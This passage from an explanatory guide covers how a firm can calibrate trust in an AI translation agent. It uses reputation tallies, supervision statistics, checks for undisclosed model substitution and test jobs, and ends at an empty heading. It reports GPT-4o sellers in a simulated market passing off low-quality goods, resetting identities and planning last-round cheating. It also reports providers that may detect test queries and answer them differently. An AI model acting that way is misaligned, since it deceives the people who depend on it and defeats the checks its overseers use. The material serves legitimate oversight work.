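The same formula, with s in place of r in the numerator, gives the number of failures the report adds. If one client had reported all 20 of K's contracts, and the firm's dealings with that client had been good eight times and bad twice, the report would add 2.3 successes and 0.8 failures. The 20 jobs would count as about three, and the firm's belief would be 0.65, too low even for checked work. The client would need 22 good dealings with the firm and no bad ones for its report to get the half weight the firm chose.

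The formula also limits how much any one party can contribute. A report from the client with eight good dealings and two bad ones can never count for more than four jobs, however many that client claims to have seen. A fixed half weight sets no limit, so a client who invented 2,000 successes would add 1,000 to the firm's tally.

In the marketplace that Jøsang and Ismail describe, however, a reporter's reputation comes from its ordinary transactions, so a client who always pays on time can have a good reputation without being able to read German. Teacy and colleagues instead judge reporters by how accurate their past opinions were. If a law firm recommended ten agents at about 90%, and they then succeeded in about 90% of the firm's jobs, its opinion of K deserves nearly full weight. If those agents succeeded in only 60%, it deserves much less.

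Other methods discount raters who disagree with the majority. This requires no history with the raters, but it relies on most of them being honest. On the Base blockchain, where more than 90% of reviewers were suspected Sybils, such a method could discount the honest ones. Judging each rater by the accuracy of its past reports avoids this problem, but a new delegator has no past reports to compare with results.

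Even honest reports can mislead. Teacy and colleagues show that a delegator can add other parties' counts to its own, as if it had observed the jobs itself, only if the agent behaves the same way toward everyone and the reporters tell the truth. They also assume that everyone defines success in the same way. K's operator might use a stronger model for its largest customers, whose favorable reports would then be true but irrelevant to a small firm. If a client regularly counts late delivery as failure but the firm doesn't mind a day's delay, the firm can often correct for the difference by counting jobs up to a day late as successes. It would learn more this way than by giving all of that client's reports less weight.

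### When to stop asking others

Reports take time to collect and may be wrong, so a delegator with plenty of its own experience may not need them. Teacy and colleagues measure whether that experience is enough by the delegator's *confidence*, the probability that the agent's true success rate is within a chosen margin of the delegator's estimate. With a margin of 0.10, the firm's confidence is about 55% when it has only the half-weighted public record and about 96% after 24 monitored successes. In their model, the delegator first calculates its confidence from its own experience alone and asks others only if that confidence is below a set minimum.

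This rule can discard useful evidence. Suppose the minimum confidence is 95% and K has succeeded in the firm's first 18 contracts. From those jobs alone, the firm's belief is 0.95 and its confidence is just over 95%, so it doesn't consult the public record. If its only choices are to keep the contract or delegate it unchecked, it delegates. But if it had included the public contract jobs at half weight, its belief would have been 0.883, below the 0.90 that unchecked contracts require. The rule is sensible when outside reports are expensive or suspect, but the firm should keep using reports that are free and credible, especially if they contain failures.

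When a delegator has little experience of its own, it can draw on other kinds of evidence. Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt (2004), in *FIRE*, combine four sources:

- The delegator's own dealings with the agent, such as the firm's 25 monitored contracts.
- The relationship between the two parties. K's operator might already supply the firm with other software under a contract that both want to renew.
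- Reports from witnesses, here K's other clients.
- Certified references, which the agent collects from past clients and presents itself.

FIRE combines sources so that there is some basis for an estimate in virtually all circumstances. A longer paper by the same researchers, *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems* (2006), starts from the problem that agents continuously enter and leave such systems, which makes existing models perform worse. In its benchmarks, FIRE helped agents choose suitable partners. This result supports combining sources, but it comes from a test environment of that period and doesn't establish how to weight the sources for a language-model agent that translates contracts.

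As with credentials, the agent can choose which references to show. If K presented only its 15 successful contracts, a delegator that added them to its tally would estimate K's success rate at 16/17, or 0.94, and would send K unchecked contracts. References are better evidence of what an agent can do at a minimum than of how often it succeeds.

### Old jobs and large jobs

Agents change, so Jøsang and Ismail give older results less weight. Before adding each new result, the delegator multiplies the earlier counts by a forgetting factor between 0 and 1. At 0.9, a job from ten jobs ago counts for about a third as much as the latest one. The delegator notices a decline sooner, but its confidence is limited. Even an endless run of successes adds up to only ten jobs' worth of evidence, so the belief can't rise above 11/12, or 0.917. K could then qualify for unchecked contracts but would never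 reach 0.986. Reaching that level would take a factor above about 0.9857, at which a job still counts for about half as much after 48 more. A firm that wants to detect changes quickly therefore has to keep paying for checks.

Jøsang and Ismail also suggest that feedback on high-value transactions could count for more. They describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two had earned good ratings by praising one another and making honest sales beforehand. Weighting feedback by the value of each sale would have made good ratings from cheap sales count for much less. But if a $50,000 contract counts as fifty jobs, one success raises a new agent's score from 0.50 to 51/52, or 0.98, though the delegator has seen it do only one job. It seems better to treat large contracts as a separate reference class and count each as one job.

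Even with partial weights, a large number of easy jobs can outweigh the whole record on the few jobs that matter. A firm might reason that K's brochures are some evidence of how well it translates legal contracts, and count each of K's 480 other jobs as one twentieth of a contract. This adds 23.25 successes and only 0.75 failures, which raises the firm's starting belief from 0.708 to 0.882.

### Counting each job once

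Adding up counts works only if they describe different jobs. Jøsang and Ismail make this a condition of their method, and Teacy and colleagues assume that opinions are independent. The condition is easy to break without noticing.

Suppose the firm publishes the results of its own 25 contracts. K's public record then shows 39 successes in 45 contracts. If the firm downloads the new record, counts it at half weight and adds its own 24 successes and one failure, it gets 44.5 and 5, which gives a belief of 0.899 instead of the correct 0.878. The error arises because the firm has counted its own contracts twice, once through the record and once directly. To avoid this, it has to remove its own entries from the record before using it.

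A law firm's recommendation may be based on contracts already in the public record. The safest practice is to collect records of individual jobs, with identifiers, instead of summary scores, because a delegator can't tell from two averages whether they include some of the same jobs.

### What a clean record proves about rare failures

A failure as rare as a lawsuit over a bad translation may never appear in a record of practical length. Suppose an agent has completed n jobs without a failure. If its true failure rate is f, the chance of such a run is (1 − f)^n. To say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below f, the delegator needs enough jobs to bring that chance down to 5%:

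n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f), rounded up

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean jobs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of successes in a row needed to rule out a given failure rate with 95% confidence is roughly 3 divided by that rate. Taken alone, K's 24 successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 11.7%, so they don't quite rule out 10%. The public record and the firm's starting values keep its estimate from being more optimistic.

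If 10% of K's contracts contain a serious error and one in a hundred of those leads to a $100,000 lawsuit, one contract in a thousand leads to a lawsuit. To rule out a rate that high, the firm would need 2,995 contracts without a lawsuit, which would take almost 29 years at two a week. A single failure increases the number of jobs needed. To show that a failure rate is below 1%, a delegator needs 299 jobs if none fail, or 473 if one does.

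The calculation assumes that the jobs are independent and similar to each other and to future ones. Contracts often aren't independent, because many share a template. If the firm's 299 contracts came from 30 templates, K would be translating much the same clauses repeatedly, and the evidence might be worth little more than 30 separate jobs. Thirty clean jobs rule out only failure rates above 9.5%. Future jobs may also differ from past ones, and a thousand clean supply contracts would be weak evidence of how well K would translate its first merger agreement.

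A longer record doesn't help with failures that the delegator's check can't detect, such as a breach of confidentiality that leaves no trace in a translation.

When failures are rare and expensive, waiting for evidence is usually a poor plan. The firm can learn faster by testing K on the clauses most likely to cause a lawsuit. It may learn more from fifty difficult liability clauses than from a thousand ordinary contracts, which might contain only a few such clauses. Otherwise, the firm has to limit the loss, for example by having a lawyer read the most important clauses.

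### How people's trust changes with use

Few people keep a tally, and the evidence about what they do instead comes mostly from programming, where an agent's developer can record how closely users supervise it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share exceeded 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is the work an agent does from when it starts until it next stops.

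Anthropic interprets the gradual rise in automatic approval as trust steadily accumulating. It also notes that Claude Code at the time asked for approval of every action unless the user changed the setting, so some of the rise may show only that people eventually found the setting. The average could also rise without any individual's trust rising, because anyone who reaches 750 sessions has chosen to keep using the product, and disappointed users may have left long before.

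Anthropic has since made automatic review the default for new sessions on several of its plans, starting August 14, 2026. A beginner who accepts the default now gives the agent about as much freedom as an experienced user did before the change, without any history with the agent to justify it.

Interruptions are just as hard to interpret. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for them, and the most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, users found the agent slow, stuck or excessive, and in 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more guidance, so a higher interruption rate doesn't show that they trust the agent less or catch more of its errors.

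*SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real programming sessions, suggests that interruptions are only a small part of supervision. In its Claude Code data, users interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the programming they left to the agent. But after about 46% of prompts, they waited for the agent to finish and then objected or asked for a correction. This rate was much the same among people who relied on the agent to write all the code. Users who let an agent run freely may still be judging its results, which is often the easier way to supervise reversible work.

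People also seem to supervise some decisions more carefully than others. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. A bad plan is easier to recognize than a bad command, and plans come up less often, so the difference may partly reflect sensible use of limited attention. But people can also stop paying attention, as the human testers in the earlier experiment did when they approved most of the dangerous commands.

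The pattern on Anthropic's general programming interface is less reassuring. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Two plausible reasons are that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come more often from experienced users. Neither is a reason to think that agents need less supervision on complex tasks.

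### Trust that depends on the task

*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, July 2026) reported how people's trust in an agent varied between tasks. Twenty computer science students each used OpenClaw, an open-source agent, for five everyday tasks in one session of about 45 minutes. After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

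| Task | How well it did | Trust | Wish for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The students' trust varied from task to task. All 20 mentioned that the agent had sent an email without asking first. One student had told it to send the email but still thought it should have waited for a review. Checking the submission had higher stakes but didn't produce this reaction, probably because the agent only named a file, which the student could look at before submitting anything.

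Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction *delegation regret*, which is regret over an action that people would not have authorized, even though the agent did it well. Much of it looks like a high threshold rather than a low belief. A sent email can't be recalled, so a student who thinks the agent writes good emails may still want to read each one. But belief probably fell too, since the students also gave the email their lowest score for success. The study can't separate the effect of the threshold from that of belief, because its trust question didn't measure how likely students thought the agent was to succeed.

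The study can't show how trust changes with use either, because every student did the tasks in the same order and in one sitting. The agent also sent emails without a preview, and a version that showed the draft first might have produced five similar rows. The study does support the narrower point that a single permission setting for an agent fits badly with how people want to use it.

### Growing reliance and calibrated trust

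All of this evidence concerns how much people rely on agents or how they feel about relying on them. Calibration also requires knowing how often the agent succeeds. Suppose K keeps failing one contract in four, but the parties discover most of the errors months later. If a firm sends K more contracts each month because it has noticed no problems, its usage data would look just like that of a firm whose growing reliance was justified.

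Anthropic's data on its own staff comes closest to linking how much people rely on an agent with how well it performs. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is what we would expect if people supervised less because the agent had improved. However, Claude itself judged which tasks were hard and whether they had succeeded, and Anthropic's employees are not typical users of its agent. The result also concerns software, which people can test by running it. Anthropic notes that verifying an agent's work in fields such as law may take significant effort, which could slow the growth of trust there.

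Human delegators can compare their own beliefs with results fairly easily. Before each job, someone at the firm writes down the probability of success, and after a proper check they record what happened. Suppose that over a year the firm gave 60 contract jobs about a 90% chance of success. If its beliefs are calibrated, around 54 should have succeeded, and anything from 50 to 58 would be unremarkable. If only 45 succeeded, the firm has been overconfident about contracts, even if it was right about its brochures. The comparison has to include a random sample of the jobs that the firm would normally leave unchecked, or the firm will learn nothing about the work it relies on most heavily.

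## Checking that the record belongs to the agent on offer

A firm's beliefs about K may have matched a year of results and still be wrong about the next contract, because K may no longer be the same agent. Clients rate a name, but a language model does the translating. It follows the operator's instructions and uses tools such as a glossary, inside a harness that controls what it sees at each step. The operator can change the model, instructions, tools or harness without changing K's name or its 525 public results. The operator can also sell the name, or abandon it and start again under another.

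### Changes to the harness and the model

A new harness can change an agent's performance even when the model stays the same. On September 3, 2026, ARC Prize, a foundation that runs AI benchmarks, scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and lets Astra carry forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so Astra can reuse earlier work.

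| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before it acts. At maximum effort, the scores in the two harnesses still differ by 36 points. Within the Standard harness, changing only the effort setting produced scores that ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%.

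People soon compared scores that weren't comparable. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison. OpenAI had already shown in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) how much the harness mattered for Sol.

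K also has to keep track of earlier work in a long contract, since a term defined on page 2 needs the same translation on page 40. If K's operator switched off a feature that preserves earlier reasoning, K might translate long contracts less consistently, even with the same model. The games are too different from contracts to predict how much less. The firm should therefore ask which model version, harness and effort setting K uses, and ask the operator to announce any change.

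If no one announces a change, the firm has to rely on indirect signs. Inconsistent terms in long documents suggest a memory problem, and a log of tool calls would show that K had stopped consulting its glossary. A sudden change in speed or price may point to a different model. New instructions are harder to notice because operators often keep them private, so the firm may learn of them only from a new kind of mistake.

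### Substitution that nobody announces

If K's operator buys access to a model from someone else, it may not know about a change either. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, audited "shadow APIs", services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where they send the requests. They tested eight advertised models on each of three popular services. They sent each of the 24 endpoints questions that different models tend to answer differently, then compared the answers with a database of known models' responses.

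At 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.8%), the answers best matched a model other than the advertised one. At another three, the model matched, but its answers were unusually far from those of the official version. The GPT-5 offered by two services resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. But some mismatches looked more like upgrades, such as an advertised GPT-5-mini that resembled the larger GPT-5.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on three honest endpoints and three with known substitutes. It wrongly flagged honest endpoints in 3% of trials and missed substitutes in 5%. At a 3% false-alarm rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce about one flag, so chance is unlikely to explain 11 flags. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a match doesn't prove which model answered or that the seller meant to deceive anyone. Results from three unofficial resellers are also weak evidence about established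 providers.

The legal results are the most worrying for a firm that translates contracts. On a test of legal reasoning, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 40 to 43 points lower through all three resellers than through Google. A firm that checked only the model's identity would have missed this, because the audit matched the model correctly at all three. The cause of the drop is unknown.

A substitute can also nearly match the official model on one test and score far lower on another. The model one reseller offered as GPT-4o-mini resembled Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model. When Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen directly, it scored 42.9% on advanced science questions, close to the official GPT-4o-mini's 44.6%. On competition mathematics, Qwen scored 3.3% and the official GPT-4o-mini scored 14.4%.

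A dishonest provider could substitute a cheaper model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), a method from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, looks for this in the returned text. It requires the weights of the claimed model, which are the numbers that determine how the model works. The auditor runs that model to see what probability it would have given to each word of a response. A response gets this score:

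z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

Surprise is higher when the words are less probable. Honest providers use different settings, which shift the scores of a whole batch, so the method first adjusts for this shift. It then counts the responses that still score above 3 and flags the provider if there are more than an honest provider's settings would normally produce.

When a substitute answered one in ten of 200 requests, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. It wrongly flagged each of 26 honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. But in one setting that imitated ordinary use, it never detected an older release of the same model answering one in ten requests, and it detected that release only 7% of the time when it answered a quarter of them.

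K's operator could use this method to check a supplier of an open model. The firm couldn't, because it sees only K's finished translation, not the requests K sent to the model. The method also doesn't work for GPT, Claude or Gemini models whose weights are private.

### Pinning, attestation and test jobs

The firm has three main ways to check that K is still the agent it knows. With *version pinning*, the operator agrees to use a named, dated version instead of whichever model is newest. With *remote attestation*, a protected area of a computer chip signs a fingerprint of the software running there, and the firm compares it with the fingerprint of an approved version. Repeat test jobs measure how well K translates now, without establishing whether it is the same agent.

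| Method | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Version pinning | The operator has promised to keep a particular version | A broken promise, or a change by the operator's supplier |
| Remote attestation | Approved software is running in the protected area | Anything outside that area, and faults in the approved software |
| Repeat test jobs | K still performs well on contracts like the firm's | A decline too small for the number of tests, or a fault the tests don't cover |

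Pinning takes little effort and should cover the instructions, tools and harness as well as the model. It also gives the firm grounds for complaint if the operator breaks the agreement. Attestation is stronger evidence, but K's operator can attest only to what it runs. If K sends its requests to a model on another company's computers, an attestation of K's harness doesn't show which model answers them. That company would have to attest to the model too.

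Test jobs need no special hardware, but detecting a moderate decline takes many of them. Suppose K used to get 90% of contracts right and now gets 75%. If the firm gives K 20 test contracts and treats five or more failures as a warning, it will notice the decline only about 59% of the time. If K hasn't changed, the firm will still raise a false alarm about 4% of the time. With 50 contracts and a warning at ten or more failures, the figures are 84% and 2.5%. At $80 per contract for a lawyer's review, 50 tests cost $4,000.

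The firm shouldn't test K only on contracts K translated correctly before. An agent that fails at random on one contract in ten would fail on about a tenth of those too, which would look like a decline. The tests also shouldn't be easy to recognize. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), a study of model substitution, warns that dishonest providers may detect test queries and treat them differently, or mix the right model's answers with a substitute's.

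For the firm's contracts, pinning with advance notice of changes is a sensible minimum. The firm can then run a batch of tests after each announced change and slip a few into ordinary work at other times. Attestation is more useful for failures that wouldn't show in the translation, such as K sending confidential text elsewhere.

### How much old evidence to keep

Suppose K's operator announces that K now uses a different model. The firm's tally on contracts is Beta(32.5, 4.5), including the starting values of one success and one failure. The firm decides to keep 30% of the evidence above those values:

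successes: 1 + 0.3 × 31.5 = 10.45

failures: 1 + 0.3 × 3.5 = 2.05

The firm's belief falls from 0.878 to 0.836, while K's public score stays at 96%. The new model may be better than the old one, but the firm has less evidence about it, so its estimate moves closer to the starting value of one half.

K still qualifies for checked contracts, but the firm now expects to earn about $44 on each instead of $56. New results also have more influence. Three failures in a row would now end K's checked contract work, compared with 11 before.

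Cutting the whole tally has the drawback of discounting K's failures too. K now needs only 136 successes in a row, down from 288, before the $10 check stops being worth its price. If the firm suspects that the new model has kept the old faults, it could discount only the successes, which gives Beta(10.45, 4.5) and a deliberately pessimistic belief of 0.699.

Keeping 30% of the evidence means counting ten old contracts as three new ones, not assuming a 30% chance that K is unchanged. If the firm thought there was a 30% chance that its old belief still applied and a 70% chance that it knew nothing about K, its belief would be 0.3 × 0.878 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.614, which would be too low even for checked work.

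The share to keep depends on how much a model change usually alters an agent's success rate. Let *d* be the typical size of that change, measured as a standard deviation. The firm's existing uncertainty about K has a variance of about 0.0028, and the change adds *d*² to it. The firm can choose the share that gives a beta curve with roughly this larger variance:

share kept = [0.1068 / (0.0028 + d²) − 3] / 35

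Here 0.1068 is the belief multiplied by its complement, 0.878 × 0.122, with a small difference due to rounding. The tally holds 35 jobs' worth of evidence, and subtracting 3 allows for the starting values and the shape of the curve.

| Typical change in success rate | Share of evidence to keep | New belief |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 74% | 0.871 |
| 5 points | 49% | 0.858 |
| 7 points | 31% | 0.838 |
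| 10 points | 15% | 0.790 |
| 15 points | 3% | 0.638 |

The firm's 30% is therefore reasonable if model changes typically move the success rate by about seven points in either direction. The firm can estimate the size of this shift from K's earlier changes, or by giving the same contracts to the old and new versions while both are available. A small change, such as a corrected glossary entry, might justify keeping nearly all of the old record. If the firm can't estimate the effect of a major change, it should keep little of the record and test the new version.

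Results from those tests count in full because they come from the agent now on offer. If the new K succeeds on 19 of 20 representative contracts, the firm's belief rises from 0.836 to 0.906. The one-time cut is separate from the forgetting factor, which applies even when nobody has announced a change.

### When someone buys the name

Under ERC-8004, a draft Ethereum specification, an agent's ratings go with its token, so a sale can separate the record from the people who earned it. The specification has no rule for resetting ratings after a transfer. However, a company that buys a working agent and continues to run it has good reason to keep its ratings.

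A transfer clears the agent's wallet, the address that signs on its behalf, and the new owner has to authorize a wallet before the agent can sign again. The new owner can also replace the file that describes the agent, but the blockchain logs every earlier link to it. Before sending K a contract, the firm can look for a transfer, a new wallet or a new file. Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Identity Registry*, a guide to the deployed version, suggests saving a fingerprint of a trusted version of the file to compare with later ones. But the operator could still run a different model at the same web address without changing the file.

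Platforms also use transfers to hand identities to their users, so a transfer doesn't always mean someone has bought a reputation. A transfer before an agent's first rating is usually harmless. If K was transferred after its 500th job, the firm should ask who now runs K and what they have kept of it.

A search for transfers of K's token will miss some sales. Under ERC-8217, another standard on Ethereum's site, an owner can bind an agent to a second token. Whoever buys the second token gains control of the agent, but the ERC-8004 ownership record doesn't change. Someone could also buy the company that operates K. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, would make agent identities impossible to transfer, but that wouldn't prevent the sale of a company or its secret keys.

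*What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) models a firm whose only asset is its name, and whose customers can't see when that name is sold. In this model there is always an active market for names, and no equilibrium in which only good firms buy good names. An equilibrium is a situation in which nobody can gain by changing their own behavior.

Bad operators may buy good names because a good name can be worth more to them than to good operators. Suppose K's name lets its owner charge $30 more per contract. A bad operator might collect this for 40 contracts before clients noticed the poor work, so the name is worth up to $1,200 to it. A good operator could earn an equally good name in 20 contracts, so K's name is worth only $600 to it, and the bad operator can outbid it.

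A traded name can still be informative. *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (Tadelis, 2001) presents a later model with hidden sales, in which a name's reputation and price rise after a success and fall after a failure. If the name's buyer kept K's model, harness and staff, much of the old evidence may still apply. If the buyer kept only the name, the firm should discard the evidence and return to a belief of 0.50.

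### New names and newcomers

An operator with a bad record can abandon its name instead of selling it. Under the firm's tally, four successes and eight failures give a belief of 0.36 in an agent. If the operator registers the agent again under a new name, the firm starts at 0.50. K's operator has no reason to do this for contracts, because K's record gives a belief above 0.50.

Friedman and Resnick (2001) study this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, using a game in which players meet at random and can change identities. If everyone treated newcomers as well as established players, a cheater could start again under a new name and lose nothing. Cooperation can survive if newcomers accept poor treatment from players with good reputations. Friedman and Resnick prove that, with many players and a small chance of mistakes, no other equilibrium can sustain significantly more cooperation.

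Honest newcomers also pay these dues, because nobody can tell them from cheaters who have started again. Suppose a capable agent with no record wants the firm's checked contracts. The firm starts with a belief of 0.50 and expects to lose $50 on the first one. If that succeeds, the firm's belief rises to 0.67 and it expects to lose about $3 on the second. After two successes, its belief is 0.75 and it expects a profit. The newcomer could cover the expected losses by offering discounts of $50 on the first contract and $4 on the second.

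But dues of $54 wouldn't deter an operator that could gain $500 by cheating and then start again, so the firm should wait longer before giving a newcomer its more valuable contracts. *Cheap Pseudonyms*, a set of seminar slides on Friedman and Resnick's paper, also lists charging operators for identifiers and having them commit to one. A $500 registration fee would remove the gain from cheating once, but it could keep out honest operators with little money. A commitment to one name avoids the fee but requires a way to stop the operator from obtaining another.

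A capable newcomer can shorten this period by taking test contracts, which require only that the firm judge the work. The newcomer's operator could also identify itself, so that the firm can see the records of the operator's earlier agents even though the new agent has a different name.

### Agents that share a model

A second agent may be less useful as a backup or reviewer if it uses the same model as K. Suppose each gets 10% of contracts wrong. If their failures are independent, both fail on 1% of contracts. More generally, the chance that both fail is

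q² + c × q(1 − q)

where q is each agent's failure rate and c is the correlation between their failures. If c is 0.5, both fail on 5.5% of contracts. When one agent fails, the other would then make a mistake on the same contract 55% of the time.

Suppose the second agent reviews K's translations for $10 each and misses an error whenever it would have failed on that contract itself. If the two agents' failures are independent, the reviewer catches 90% of K's errors, and the firm's belief in K must be at least about 0.53 for checked work. If the failures have a correlation of 0.5, the reviewer catches 45%, and the belief must be at least about 0.85. After K's model change, the firm's belief in K is 0.836, so it could use K with the independent reviewer but not with the correlated one.

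The firm can't detect this correlation from the agents' separate public records, because the agents have usually done different jobs. Both could have a 90% success rate whether or not they would fail on the same contracts. The firm has to give both agents the same test contracts and compare their mistakes. If both mistranslate the same clause in the same unusual way, they may share a model or another component. Agreement on correct translations is much weaker evidence, because good translators should often agree.

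The reseller audit found a similar pattern. The resold Gemini-2.5-flash gave answers to medical questions that were consistent with the official version's in 49.57% to 49.65% of cases, depending on the reseller. On one question about a patient in labor, all three resellers returned the same wrong answer in every run. The resellers may have shared a supplier or used similar settings, but Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause.

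A shared model can also help a newcomer, because K's results are then some evidence of how the newcomer will perform. If the firm counted 10% of its evidence about K's old model toward a new agent that uses it, the new agent would start at Beta(4.15, 1.35), with a belief of 0.755 instead of 0.50. That would qualify it for checked contracts without discounts. The firm should keep this share small, because the newcomer's instructions, tools and harness may be quite different from K's.

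## Dealing with agents that behave well for the record

A record can be accurate and belong to the right agent but still mislead, because the agent may have behaved well only when it benefited from doing so. In each of K's past jobs, its operator had a reason to protect the client's confidential text, since a breach could have lost the operator later work. That reason weakens if one contract becomes unusually valuable to an outsider, or if the operator is about to leave the business.

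Let V be the profit the operator expects from future work, g its gain from one breach, and d the chance that clients discover the breach and stop hiring K. Leaving out the fee for the current job, which the operator collects either way, its expected payoffs are

keeping to the limits: V

breaking them: g + (1 − d)V

An operator profits from breaking the limits when the gain, g, is greater than dV, the chance of discovery multiplied by the value of its future contracts. Suppose the operator expects 100 more contracts at a profit of $10 each, so V is $1,000, and a competitor of the firm offers $600 for the terms of a supply contract. If the chance of discovery is 80%, the operator's expected loss is $800, so it should refuse. If the next job is a merger agreement whose terms would sell for $5,000, the operator would profit even if discovery were certain. If the operator plans to close after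 ten more contracts, V is only $100, so accepting the $600 offer would be profitable.

Something similar seems to happen among human sellers. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2010 study by Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu in which negative feedback about eBay sellers rose by 44% before they left the site. Some of those sellers may have become careless rather than dishonest, but their buyers were worse off either way.

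The firm can't predict such a change from its tally, because an honest agent and one waiting for a better opportunity can have identical entries. Past jobs are good evidence about the next one only if the temptation was similar. Under graduated authority, a firm gives K more valuable contracts as its record improves, which also raises g. The firm therefore needs a second cap besides the one based on its belief in K. With V at $1,000 and d at 80%, it shouldn't give K anything that an outsider would pay more than $800 for.

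### A simulated market of AI sellers

K's operator can do this calculation itself, but a language model whose operator tells it to maximize profit might also act on it. Lei and colleagues tested this in TruthMarketTwin, a simulated market in which GPT-4o, a 2024 model, played every buyer and seller. They ran each condition five times, with ten sellers, ten buyers and ten rounds per run.

Sellers chose whether to make high-quality or low-quality goods and how to advertise them. Buyers saw the advertised quality and the seller's ratings, but discovered the true quality only after paying. The platform set the prices:

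| | High quality | Low quality |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to make | $4 | $2 |
| Price if advertised as such | $8 | $3 |
| Value to the buyer | $12 | $4 |

A seller earned $4 from an honest sale of a high-quality item and $6 from passing off a low-quality item as high quality, which cost the buyer $4. In one version of the market, buyers could respond only by giving a bad rating. In the other, a seller could also attach a *warrant*, an $8 stake behind a claim of high quality. A buyer who received a low-quality item could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the stake, leaving the seller with a $2 loss. If buyers challenge with probability p, cheating under a warrant earns 6 − 8p on average, which is less than honesty earns once p exceeds one quarter.

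In the market with ratings alone, the researchers interviewed every seller in every round about five ways to exploit a reputation system. The sellers did not remember the interviews.

| Weakness | What the seller would do | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Exit | Sell low quality in a last round, after which its reputation disappears | 100% |
| Re-entry | Reset its identity to clear bad reviews | 63.4% |
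| Initial window | Sell low quality before buyers have any history to consult | 43.4% |
| Value imbalance | Cut prices to build a high reputation quickly | 23.2% |
| Reputation lag | Cheat before bad ratings become visible | 16.2% |

These are answers to hypothetical questions with two options each. For the exit question, sellers had to imagine that the current round was the last, so the 100% doesn't mean that every seller was planning to cheat from the start. The value-imbalance question is the closest to K's case, but it doesn't measure value imbalance as Lei and colleagues define it, which is building a reputation on small sales and exploiting it on large ones. Sellers had to say whether they would cut prices to gain a reputation, "potentially to leverage it later", and an honest newcomer could also say yes.

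The sellers' actions were less extreme than their answers. In the runs with interviews, about 26% of listed units were low-quality goods advertised as high quality, and sellers reset their identities about 11 times per run. In the runs that compared the two versions of the market, the share of misrepresented units was only about 13% under ratings alone. Sellers in those runs also didn't generally switch to low quality in the last round. From the second round on, they offered an average of 10 to 13 low-quality units per round, including honestly labeled ones, although their budgets allowed 90.

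The warrant improved nearly everything that Lei and colleagues measured:

| Average per run | Ratings alone | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeits sold | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| All units sold | 357.0 | 461.6 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

However, the experiment gives little evidence of how sellers behave when a bad rating loses them work, because buyers had so much money that they bought every item on sale. A seller with terrible ratings lost no sales, so V in the payoff comparison did not depend on the seller's conduct. A seller interested only in profit would have cheated on every unit and made $54 a round, compared with $16 from honest high-quality goods. GPT-4o cheated far less than that, perhaps because it was told in its instructions that a higher rating might attract more buyers.

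The profit figures also suggest that the warrants worked by deterrence. Sellers earned what they would have if no buyer had ever won a challenge, so those who sold the remaining 14 counterfeits apparently kept the full $6 on each. Warrants were optional, so a cheat could leave them off, and a buyer gets the full benefit only by refusing claims of high quality that are not backed by a warrant.

Lei and colleagues also posted messages about financial trouble where the sellers could read them. Warrants cut the average number of counterfeits from 7.4 to zero after news of higher platform fees, and from 9.6 to 1.0 after news of a large loan payment due within a week. After news of a price war, the average fell only from 9.8 to 8.0 with warrants, a difference well within the variation between runs.

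### When the seller knows what the buyer needs

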